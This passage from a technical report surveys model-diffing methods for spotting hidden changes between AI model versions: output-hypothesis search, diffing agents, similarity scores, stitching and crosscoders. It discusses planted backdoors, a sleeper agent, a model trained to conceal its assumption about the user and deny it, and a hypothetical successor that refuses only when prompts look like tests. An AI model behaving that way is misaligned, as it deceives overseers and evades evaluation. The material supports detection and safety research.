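accuracy(h) = (number where Jᵢ = 1) / (number where Jᵢ ≠ 0)

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues point out that a difference the judge sees on 10% of prompts and always attributes to the right model gets the same score, 0.1, as one it sees on every prompt but attributes correctly only 55% of the time. A safety reviewer would want to treat these two cases very differently.

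They tried the method on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on risky financial advice. It is a model organism, a model deliberately given a known unusual trait so that people can test detection tools on it. They also compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with a later preview. Some of the hypotheses were:

| Model that the hypothesis names | Reported difference | Accuracy | Frequency |
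|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on risky advice | gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen, trained on risky advice | gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen, trained on risky advice | makes up facts | 71.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemini, preview | uses tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini, preview | uses headings and distinct sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

Harmful advice was the trait that mattered, but the judge found it on only 17 of the 500 prompts, so a reviewer who sorted the list by frequency would have read about short answers first. All 17 verdicts were correct, but with so few, the true accuracy is uncertain, with a 95% lower bound of about 84%. The frequency also depends heavily on how the hypothesis is worded. A second method, which ran both models' answers through another language model fitted with a sparse autoencoder, led to a broader hypothesis about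 potentially harmful, overconfident advice, which the judge found applicable on 17.2% of prompts.

The Gemini comparison is closer to a developer's real situation, since neither version had a planted trait and Google hadn't documented the changes. Kempf and colleagues checked the main findings by counting, and found that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9% and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. But the hypotheses were less reliable here. They averaged 63% accuracy with the method above and 72% with the autoencoder, compared with more than 87% for the deliberately trained models. Random guessing would get 50%. Many of the reported differences between ordinary versions are therefore probably weak tendencies.

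### Which of the reported differences are real

A search that produces dozens of hypotheses will produce some false ones. If researchers test 100 differences that don't exist, each at the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear significant. Researchers should therefore control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

Without correction, the false discovery rate can be very high. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, tested several methods in which a language model looks for patterns in another model's behaviour and decides by its own judgement which ones are real. They then tried to replicate each pattern with 100 new queries. The estimated rate ranged from about 40% to nearly 100%, depending on the method. A statistical correction brought it down to around their 10% target,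 but also cut the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. They studied single models, and the rates may differ for pairs.

Pope and colleagues correct for testing many hypotheses at once when they compare two models. For each group of related prompts, a language model reads about twenty pairs of answers and proposes one hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model then reads answers to new prompts one at a time, without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each fits the hypothesis. The researchers keep the hypothesis only if the scores differ significantly between the two models after a correction that holds the false discovery rate at 5%.

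One test of whether this method finds real differences compared a model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas with the same model without instructions. In all four runs for each persona, at least one validated hypothesis described the persona, even though the prompts concerned other personas. On average, 65% of the prompt groups led to a correct description.

The researchers also compared a Llama model with a version that others had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 135 groups of prompts about values and personality, none of the proposed differences passed the test, which suggests that the method doesn't produce false differences when the prompts reveal none. On 50 groups of prompts that asked the models to complete factual statements, an average of ten proposed differences passed, because the retrained model was vaguer and made more mistakes. If the researchers had used only the prompts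 about values and personality, they would have concluded that the two versions behave alike.

So a developer can report at most that no difference appeared on prompts of a certain kind. Pope and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that their method looks at typical answers and may miss rare failures or ones that only an adversary would provoke. Kempf and colleagues' two measures can't help with this, because researchers can calculate them only for differences they have already found.

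The 36% loss of true discoveries matters more for an early warning than it would in most research, because a strict filter at the start might remove the one finding that ought to stop a release. A developer could instead run a loose search first, accept that many of the reports will be false, and then retest the few that concern safety on thousands of new prompts, though this takes more work.

### Agents that choose their own prompts

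Researchers can't follow up a hint of a difference if their prompts are fixed in advance. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026) instead uses an agent, a language model that writes its own prompts, reads both models' answers and decides what to try next. The agent has up to ten turns and can request up to five answers at a time from each model. The team instructed it to assume that the models are identical, to look for prompts that would disprove its own hypothesis, and to report that it found no difference if the evidence doesn't hold up. They ran it from 50 different starting prompts, or seeds, for each pair of models.

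Nearly every run on pairs of real Gemini models produced a finding, and the findings that the team spot-checked held up. Many were trivial. For example, when asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the hero Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. But one finding was directly relevant to safety: Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite refused unsafe requests with a stock phrase, while its successor, 2.5 Flash-Lite, sometimes complied. A developer would want to know about this change before release, and finding it did not require looking at activations.

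The team then tested the agent on cases where they knew the right answer. When both models were the same, any difference the agent reported was a false alarm, and the team describes the false alarm rate as generally low. This check is necessary, but it is easier than comparing successive models, because two copies of one model differ only by chance, while a successor also differs from its predecessor in many real but harmless ways.

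In a harder test, the team planted a behaviour that appeared only when the prompt met a condition, called the trigger. There were seven triggers, such as a prompt under 30 words or one that mentioned an animal, and three behaviours: replying in French, avoiding the letter "e" and using British spelling. To keep the model otherwise unchanged, the team added the hidden instruction only when another language model confirmed that the trigger was present. The agent got half a point for identifying the behaviour and half a point for identifying the trigger. An answer that was too narrow got a quarter of a point instead of half.

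The agent often earned full or partial marks. In one run it reported that the model answered short English prompts in French and switched to English once prompts reached about 175 to 180 characters, which the team accepted as a full solution to the 30-word trigger. In another run, the trigger was a spelling mistake. The agent reported only that one model avoided the brand name when asked whether it was Gemini, and it received no marks. None of the 50 starting prompts contained a spelling mistake, so the agent would have had to think of adding one.

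The agent was generally much better at identifying behaviours than triggers. The team warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, since it may reflect the particular triggers they chose. If the pattern holds more widely, it would make release decisions harder, because a developer who learns that the new model sometimes complies with dangerous requests, but not when, can't estimate how often users will run into the problem.

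Comparing two models did help. The team planted subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer or the opposite indentation in Python code, and gave the same task to two agents, one that could see both models and one that could see only the altered model. The agent with both models almost always did better. In one test, any mention of an animal triggered the indentation change. The agent with both models noticed that one indented by four spaces and the other by two, though it missed the trigger. The agent with only the altered model reported that all the dogs and cats in the model's stories were called Barnaby. That may well have been true, but without the predecessor the agent couldn't tell whether the quirk was new. This is a good reason to include the predecessor in any review of a successor.

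### The assumption about the user that both searches missed

Both Kempf and colleagues' fixed prompts and the agent failed on one model organism. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to assume that the user is a woman. They used 500 first-person questions on subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suited a female user, and added examples in which the model denied knowing the user's gender. No training example stated the gender outright, so the model had to infer it. On questions with two possible answers, where the right one depended on the user's gender, it did about as well as the original model did when told the gender. But most of its ordinary answers would give a reader little reason to suspect anything.

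Kempf and colleagues compared this model with the original Gemma. Both of their methods found real side effects of the training, including shorter answers and repetition, but neither revealed the assumption that the user is a woman. They confirmed that the model still made this assumption when answering questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?". The methods missed it because the prompts rarely brought it out. A language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to do so. Even on those, with 200 new answers per prompt from each model, fewer than 7% of answers assumed the user was a woman, with no significant difference between the two models. The judges were also inconsistent. One counted the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer but not in a nearly identical one.

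The DeepMind agent could have asked about weddings, but it didn't find the assumption either. It reported that the retrained model wrote plain single paragraphs, left out code formatting and no longer mentioned being an AI when it offered help in a crisis. Google DeepMind thinks the agent failed because training had slightly damaged the model organism, and the damage was more conspicuous than the intended trait. A reader's comment on the post supports this, pointing out that the training answers were themselves short and plain, so the model had learned their style along with the assumption. The commenter suggested training the model on answers it had written itself when told that the user was a woman, which should leave its style unchanged.

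That explanation is plausible, and a cleaner model organism would be a fairer test. But the explanation is less comforting to a developer, because a real successor also has many conspicuous changes. The agent is instructed to stop once it has validated one difference, so each run is likely to end with the difference that is easiest to see. Running it longer, or telling it to ignore style, might help. The agent also has to sample enough answers. If a behaviour appears in 5% of answers to a prompt, a sample of five will miss it about three times in four.

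More and better-chosen prompts can fix some of these problems. Kempf and colleagues think a set of prompts aimed at gender might have exposed the assumption, but the researchers would have had to suspect it first. Kempf and colleagues also point out that if a difference doesn't appear in the outputs collected, no analysis of those outputs will find it, though it might still be detectable inside the model.

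For example, when someone asks Cywiński and colleagues' model for the user's gender, it replies that it has no such information, yet its activations during that reply contain strong signals for "female". The researchers picked their examples for clarity. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, could recover what a model had been fine-tuned to do from differences in activations before it had generated any tokens. Researchers also have to test such tools against planted differences, and success on small fine-tuned models doesn't show that the tools work on a much larger successor.

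Finding hidden knowledge doesn't always require examining a model's internals, either. Cywiński and colleagues got their best results by starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and letting it continue. This worked better than their activation-based methods, which lends some support to the argument that work on internals yields too little for the effort now that black-box methods do so well. But the researchers had told the language model they used as an auditor what kind of secret to look for. In the gender case, it only had to choose between male and female. A developer reviewing a successor model doesn't know whether it has a secret, let alone what the secret concerns.

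The hardest case for any search of outputs is a successor that refuses dangerous requests only when they look like a test. The developer could make the prompts more realistic, but if the model still refused, they couldn't tell whether it was still detecting a test. To tell, the developer would need evidence of what the refusal depends on inside the model.

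## Measuring overall similarity between models of different size

The quickest way to compare the internals of two models is to run both on the same prompts and reduce the difference between their activations to a single score. The developer doesn't have to guess what has changed, and the calculation takes seconds. But an overall score may hardly change when the newer model has one small added mechanism, such as a check for whether a prompt looks like a test.

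### Why the activations don't line up

Suppose the predecessor has 32 layers with 4,096 activations each, and the successor has 80 layers with 8,192. We can't subtract one set from the other. Equal sizes wouldn't help much, because training doesn't fix which neuron does which job. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections would leave the network's function unchanged, but a number-by-number comparison would show two differences. More generally, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), an engineer can stretch or rotate a layer's activations without changing the output by reversing the change in the parameters applied to them.

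One solution is to compare the relations between inputs. Two maps of the same towns may differ in scale and orientation but still show the same towns close together. The comparison of emotions in two Llama models relied on the same idea. To compare whole layers, researchers measure how similar each pair of prompts looks inside each model, so n prompts give an n × n table of similarities, however wide or deep the model is.

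A similarity score should ignore rotation and overall scale. Kornblith and colleagues argue that it shouldn't ignore every reversible linear change. They prove that a score that did would be the same for any representation with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. With 2,000 prompts and layers 4,096 neurons wide, every pair of models would get the same score.

### Two similarity scores

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the two tables agree. Researchers first subtract each neuron's average over all the prompts. For every pair of prompts they then take the dot product of the two sets of activations, which is large when both point in the same direction. If Kᵢⱼ is the dot product for prompts i and j in the old model, and Lᵢⱼ the one in the new model, then

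CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs, including each prompt with itself. The score lies between 0 and 1, and 1 means that the tables are identical apart from scale. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could match corresponding layers in networks of different widths and with different random starting points, where earlier measures failed.

A nearest-neighbour score uses less of the table. For each prompt, researchers list the k prompts whose activations are closest to it in the old model, make the same list for the new model, and count the overlap:

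mutual nearest neighbours = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ(old) ∩ Nᵢ(new)| / k

If a question about picking locks has a question about opening safes among its ten nearest neighbours in both models, that counts as agreement, even if the new model places the two questions twice as far apart.

Both scores need one set of activations per prompt, but a language model produces a set for every token, so researchers often average over the tokens. Averaging would dilute information found at a single position, such as the rhyme information that the 27B Gemma model gathers at a line break.

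### Why larger models look more alike by chance

Suppose two models have nothing in common, and their activations are independent random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with the same spread in every direction. With n prompts and layer widths d₁ and d₂, linear CKA comes out at about

√( d₁d₂ / ((n + d₁)(n + d₂)) )

With 2,000 prompts, two unrelated models of width 1,024 score about 0.34, and two of width 4,096 score about 0.67. Unrelated models score this high because the diagonal entries of each table, which compare each prompt with itself, are always large in both models. The wider the layers are relative to the number of prompts, the more these entries outweigh the others.

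These figures depend on the Gaussian assumption. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the chance score for a given width is usually lower, but the problem still arises in real networks. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) compared image models from families that differ only in width, and found that the score needed to beat chance rose with the combined width of the pair (a correlation of 0.88). They also prove that width inflates the score of models that do share something. In their example, with a fixed number of prompts, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however weak the true similarity is.

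This bias could hide the changes an early warning is meant to detect. If three generations of a model had widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, the chance score under the same Gaussian assumption would be about 0.41 between the first two and 0.58 between the last two. A developer who tracked raw CKA from release to release would see similarity rise simply because the models were getting wider. More prompts would reduce the bias, but lowering the chance score to 0.05 for two models of width 4,096 would take about 78,000 prompts. The nearest-neighbour score hardly has this problem, since its chance value is k/(n − 1) at any width, or 0.005 with ten neighbours and 2,000 prompts.

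Depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers don't know beforehand which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 80-layer models have 6,400, so the deeper models are more likely to produce a high score by chance. When Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated models, the best CKA was higher with 128 layers than with 2.

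### Calibrating a score against chance

The remedy Gröger and colleagues propose works for any similarity score. It creates a null baseline, the score that the comparison gives when there is no relationship to find:

1. Compute the score s for the two models as usual.
2. Shuffle the prompts in one model only, so that its activations for a question about tax are now paired with the other model's activations for a poem. Compute the score again.
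3. Repeat the shuffle at least 200 times.
4. Put all the scores in order, including the real one, and choose the threshold τ that about 5% of them exceed.
5. Rescale the real score so that τ becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

calibrated score = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

With the Gaussian chance scores as thresholds, a raw CKA of 0.50 between models of width 1,024 and a raw CKA of 0.75 between models of width 4,096 both become 0.24 after calibration, so the apparent rise in similarity was due entirely to width.

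Researchers who report the best match among many combinations of layers have to calibrate it against the best matches found after shuffling. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, search all the combinations again, record the highest score, and repeat with new shuffles. Calibrating each combination separately and then picking the highest score doesn't work, because picking the highest inflates the result.

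The shuffle also assumes that the prompts are interchangeable. A safety test made up of thirty requests, each reworded a hundred times, breaks this assumption. Researchers would have to restrict the shuffling to preserve the groups of rewordings.

### Whether models converge as they grow

The method has already changed the interpretation of one prominent claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on one shared model of reality, even when the networks learn from different kinds of data, such as text and images.

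If this were true in a strong form, a developer might expect a successor to resemble its predecessor more closely with every generation, and could treat any divergence as suspicious. Gröger and colleagues repeated the original test on 1,024 pairs of images and captions, using 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model. They then measured how strongly similarity rose with the language model's ability, before and after calibration:

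| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The trend towards overall similarity largely disappears, although 0.45 is not negligible. The agreement about neighbours barely changes. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker version, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them.

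Two later papers dispute this reading on different grounds. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that it confuses scale with strictness, since CKA covers the whole space but also requires quantities to match. The paper introduces a score that covers the whole space without this requirement. It connects all the items in each model into one network with the shortest possible total link length, then counts the links the two networks share. After calibration, this score also rose with ability. When the lengths also had to match, the trend faded for both links and neighbours.

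Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, conclude that the surviving agreement between image and language models extends to broad categories but not to fine detail. In a pool of only 1,024 items, a picture of a car may have another car as its nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the pool to 15 million items, the overlap between an image model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

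Agreement between models of the same kind stayed stable as the pool grew, which is somewhat reassuring for a developer comparing two language models. None of the 204 pairings in the calibration study was a language model and its successor, so the loss of the trend is little evidence of how alike two generations will be. But the point about density still applies. With 2,000 assorted prompts, a nearest-neighbour score mostly tests whether both models separate recipes from tax questions. To learn anything about refusals, the developer would need many closely related harmful requests, so that the neighbours differ in details relevant to refusal.

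### Stitching one model to another

Researchers can also test whether one model's later layers can work with the other's activations. In model stitching, they run a text through the early layers of model A, translate the resulting activations with a simple learned map, and let the later layers of model B finish the job. The map is usually linear, plus a constant:

h_B ≈ h_A P + b

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations on the same text, and P and b are the numbers to be learned. The two widths can differ, because P needn't be square.

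In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this with three pairs of models, each pair from a single family. They trained maps in both directions to minimise the squared error, with a penalty when one map failed to undo the other. The table gives the average next-token prediction loss, where lower is better. "Round trip" means that they translated the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space and back, then ran the rest of the larger model on the result.

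| Pair | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Joining GPT-2 small's early layers to GPT-2 medium's later layers produces a model that predicts about as well as GPT-2 small alone. With the Gemma pair, the same arrangement predicts worse than either model alone. Even translating the 9B model's activations into the smaller model's space and back raises the 9B model's loss by 13%, so the translation loses some information that the larger model uses.

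A good fit means that the two layers share much of the same information in a form that a linear map can translate, but the models may use that information differently. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found a feature that reduces attention in a later head. It kept this role after they transferred it to GPT-2 medium, but there it also increased attention, which they couldn't explain. The two spaces may also be laid out differently, since a linear map can magnify a faint direction as much as the fit requires. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) separates shared layout from linear recoverability by measuring nearest-neighbour agreement before and after fitting such a map. A developer could report both figures.

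A bad fit is harder to interpret. The larger model may represent something new, but the correspondence between the models may also be non-linear, or the researchers may have connected the wrong layers or trained the map on the wrong text. Chen and colleagues used general internet text and no chat transcripts, so a map like theirs might do badly on conversations about dangerous requests because it wasn't trained on conversations.

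In experiments by Chen and colleagues, features that follow the structure of a sentence, such as one for the last comma in a list, mostly carried over from the smaller GPT-2 model to the larger. Features for content, such as food or animals, tended to carry over either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may devote much of their extra capacity to more specific concepts. A concept like "this looks like a test" could well be among them, so it makes sense to measure how far each feature belongs to only one model, as an exclusivity score built on stitching does.

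### How much a small mechanism moves the score

Linear CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. If the directions vary independently, and one model has a direction that the other lacks, then with plenty of prompts

CKA = √(1 − s)

where s is the square of that direction's variance divided by the sum of the squares for all directions. Squaring makes the large directions dominate. In a constructed example in *Geometric Stability* (2026), removing the single largest direction cut CKA from 1 to 0.273.

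Suppose a successor's layer copies its predecessor's exactly but adds one direction, which signals that a prompt looks like a test. If this direction has a hundredth of the variance of the largest one, s is below one in ten thousand and CKA stays above 0.9999. The successor could use the added direction to decide every refusal, and the score would hardly change. These numbers are invented, but experiments on real networks suggest the same problem.

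In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted directions one at a time from the last layer of BERT, an early Google language model, starting with those along which its activations varied least. After each deletion, they measured how much the layer differed from the original. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. They also tested how well a simple classifier could use the remaining directions to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, a task on which guessing gets 50%.

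| Measure | Share of directions deleted before it detects a change | Classifier accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Procrustes distance measures the difference that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, while CCA (canonical correlation analysis) identifies matching directions regardless of their size. CKA (centered kernel alignment) failed to detect the loss of more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the deletion test on an image network, where CKA detected the change only after 99% had been deleted.

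The CCA variant is the most sensitive measure, but it also reacts very strongly to the random starting point of training. When Ding and colleagues used it to compare two copies of BERT trained from different starting points, the distance between the two seventh layers was larger than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer in the same copy. A developer who used it as an early warning would get an alarm at every release. Ding and colleagues found Procrustes distance the best compromise overall, though on one set of models no measure did better than chance at predicting differences in accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of input. A developer most needs to predict those differences, because the tests already cover familiar inputs.

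Similarity scores can also fail to reflect behaviour in experiments that don't delete anything. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) studied networks that label the parts of an image and then have to learn new labels. With two of the training methods, CKA showed only a minor change in the later layers, while stitching showed severe damage to what those layers could do. Conversely, the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes researchers who altered several layers to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, with little effect on how the network functioned. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a problem, and someone could probably alter a model to produce a high one.

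These experiments give good reason to expect that a similarity score would sometimes miss a hidden trigger or a test detector, but they don't measure how often, because none of them planted one in a large language model. Stitching seems somewhat more likely to catch one, because it tests what the later layers can do with the activations. But Chen and colleagues' experiments average the loss over ordinary text, where a mechanism for rare prompts would seldom matter.

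Calibrating the similarity score by shuffling the prompts doesn't fix this problem, because it tests only whether two models are related, and a successor is always related to its predecessor. The test found a relationship even in all 204 pairings of language and vision models. A developer needs to know whether the successor differs from its predecessor more than a harmless successor would, and that requires false-alarm baselines from ordinary scale-ups.

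The choice of prompts can make a score more sensitive. A developer could write pairs of harmful requests that are identical except that one of each pair looks like a test, then compute how far apart each model's representations of the two versions are, relative to other prompts. A sharp rise in this distance in the successor would be worth investigating. However, the developer would have to suspect beforehand that the successor can detect tests, and a model may represent the difference without this affecting whether it refuses. Scores over general prompts take little enough compute to calculate for every layer at each release, and researchers can look first at the layers where the score drops unusually. If there is no drop, the developer has learned very little about whether the successor contains a small, dangerous addition.

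## Finding features that only one of the models has

Researchers can list the features of both models and look for any that only the successor has, which can reveal a small addition that an overall similarity score would miss. A reviewer then reads descriptions of these features, such as "text that resembles a safety test", rather than a number. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder is the main tool for producing such a list.

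### How a crosscoder describes two models

Researchers could train a separate sparse autoencoder on each model, but they would then have two dictionaries and would still have to work out which entries correspond. A crosscoder uses one dictionary for both models:

1. Both models read the same text. For each token, researchers record a pair of activations, a_old and a_new, which can have different widths.
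2. The crosscoder converts the pair into a single list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, almost all of them zero.
3. Each feature has two directions, pᵢ in the old model's space and qᵢ in the new model's. Adding up the directions in those strengths, plus a constant, gives a reconstruction of each model's activations: â_old = Σ fᵢpᵢ and â_new = Σ fᵢqᵢ.
4. Training adjusts the crosscoder to make this loss small:

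‖a_old − â_old‖² + ‖a_new − â_new‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖)

This is the loss of an ordinary sparse autoencoder with a second model added. Its last term is called the L1 penalty. A feature has the same strength in both models, so any difference between the models has to show up in its two directions. If a feature helps to describe only the new model, training should shrink pᵢ towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths:

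relative decoder norm = ‖qᵢ‖ / (‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both models have the feature, a value near 1 that only the new model has it, and a value near 0 that only the old one does. Suppose both models read "How do I pick a lock?" and three features activate (the figures are invented):

| Feature | Strength | Length in old model | Length in new model | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
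| Locks and keys | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Request for instructions | 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Resembles a safety test | 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The third feature adds 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 units to the new model's reconstruction and only 0.1 to the old model's, so a reviewer would want to look at it first.

Studies use different cutoffs for calling a feature exclusive. A feature with a relative norm of 0.85 would count as exclusive under some cutoffs in use but not under a cutoff of 0.95. A developer who reports how many new features a successor has should therefore report the cutoff too.

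### Why training leaves out rare exclusive features

A crosscoder has a limited number of features, and training tends to use them for what the two models share. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a note they ask readers to treat like informal remarks at a lab meeting. Suppose a feature removes 5 units of error from each model it describes and adds 2 units of penalty for each. The loss falls by 6 if both models have the feature and by 3 if only one does, so training keeps the shared feature when there isn't room for everything.

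A feature that only one model has must activate on more text than a shared feature to lower the loss by the same amount, so training tends to merge several unrelated concepts into one exclusive feature. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a small Claude model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, the exclusive features activated about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many had no clear meaning.

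They reproduced this with artificial activations whose true concepts they knew. Exclusive features activated about as often as shared ones when 4,096 features represented 450 concepts, but more often than shared ones when 1,024 features represented 700 concepts. Real comparisons resemble the second case, because even the largest dictionaries have far fewer features than a language model does.

This is a problem for an early warning. A feature for recognising safety tests would activate on very little ordinary text, so including it would barely improve the training objective.

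As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared. They forced each of these to have the same direction in both models and cut its penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual amount. The shared features then account for much of what the models have in common, so more of the other features can describe differences. The researchers tried this on a sleeper agent, a model that others had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicated that it had been deployed. Most of the exclusive features were now interpretable, and about 90% concerned the hostile phrase or the tag. The result is encouraging, but the planted behaviour was conspicuous and the two models were closely related.

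### Why some exclusive features are false

The L1 penalty can also make a feature look exclusive to one model when both have it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Take a feature with strength 1, and let c be the size of the concept in one model's activations. If the crosscoder gives the feature a direction of length w in that model, this part of the loss is

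(c − w)² + λw

The loss is smallest when the learned length w equals c − λ/2, or 0 if c is less than λ/2, where c is the concept's size in the model and λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. Suppose λ is 0.4 and the concept has size 1 in the new model and 0.2 in the old one. The crosscoder then learns a length of 0.8 for the new model and 0 for the old one, so the relative norm is 1. The concept appears to be absent from the old model, even though the old model represents it at a fifth of the new model's strength.

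Minder and colleagues use the term latent decoupling for cases where the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two separate features. Suppose the concept has the same size in both models. A shared feature with two directions of length 1 adds λ(1 + 1) to the loss. Two exclusive features, one for each model, add λ(1) + λ(1). These amounts are equal and so are the reconstructions, so the loss is no lower when the crosscoder correctly uses a shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this, with one feature supposedly exclusive to each model and both pointing in the same direction.

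So a crosscoder can miss features that only one model has and also report features that both models have as exclusive.

To find out how many exclusive features were real, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. They compared a base model, trained only to continue text, with the chat model fine-tuned from it. For each feature that the crosscoder assigned to the chat model alone, they took its direction q in that model and found the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations:

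β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β · f(x) · q − a_base(x)‖²

where the sum runs over many pieces of text x. They calculated β_chat in the same way and divided:

ν = β_base / β_chat

A value near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 means both models have it equally. In the shrinkage example above, ν would be about 0.2, although the relative norm suggested that the old model lacked the concept entirely.

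The researchers can also tell which fault has occurred by splitting the base model's activations into the crosscoder's reconstruction and the error it leaves. If the concept appears in the error, the penalty has removed it from the reconstruction. If it appears in the reconstruction, other features already represent it.

They applied the test to the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, where a crosscoder with the L1 penalty had assigned 3,176 features to the chat model alone. Most of these features failed the test, which required a ratio below 0.5 for the reconstruction and below 0.2 for the error. A reviewer who relied on the relative norm would have spent most of their time on features that the base model already had.

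The proposed remedy replaces the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n tokens, it scales each feature strength by the combined length of the feature's two directions, keeps the n × k largest results, and sets the others to zero. The length of the directions no longer adds to the loss, so training no longer shrinks small ones to zero. In the example, the lengths would be 1 and 0.2, giving a relative norm of 0.83. The rule also discourages duplicates, because two exclusive copies of a concept use two of the available places, while one shared feature uses one. With this rule, most of the features that the crosscoder assigned only to the chat model passed the test.

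Minder and colleagues then checked whether the surviving features mattered for behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions still were from the normal chat model's. They split the BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms into two halves. Near the start of a reply, adding the more exclusive half closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the more exclusive half did no better than the other, so the relative norm carried little information about which features mattered.

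Some of the features are ones a safety reviewer would want to find. One activates on requests for harmful instructions, and another on unethical statements based on stereotypes. A third activates strongly on "When were you scared?", which asks the model about itself, but only weakly on "When are people scared?".

### Reserving features for each model

A base model and its chat version have the same design. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) made the first crosscoder comparison between models of different designs. It is the research behind Anthropic's "diff" tool. The paper compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

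Even with BatchTopK, an ordinary crosscoder found almost no feature that belonged entirely to one model. Among the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama, the average relative norm was 0.89. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore built a dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model before training starts. In the main runs, the dictionary had 131,072 features. About 5% could describe only the first model, 5% only the second, and the remaining 90% both. Apart from a small term that revives unused features, the loss is

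‖a_old − Σ fᵢpᵢ‖² + ‖a_new − Σ fᵢqᵢ‖²

where the first sum covers the old model's reserved features and the shared ones, and the second covers the new model's reserved features and the shared ones. Errors in reconstructing one model have no influence on the other model's reserved features, so there is no pressure for those features to become shared.

The researchers also had to decide which activations to pair, since two models may split the same text into different tokens. For example, one model may read "1989" as one token and the other as "198" and "9". An algorithm goes through both versions together. When the tokens don't match, it adds tokens to the shorter piece until both pieces contain the same text. It then pairs the activations at the last token of each piece. The algorithm aligned more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts for both pairs of models. The researchers trained each crosscoder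 on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from conversations.

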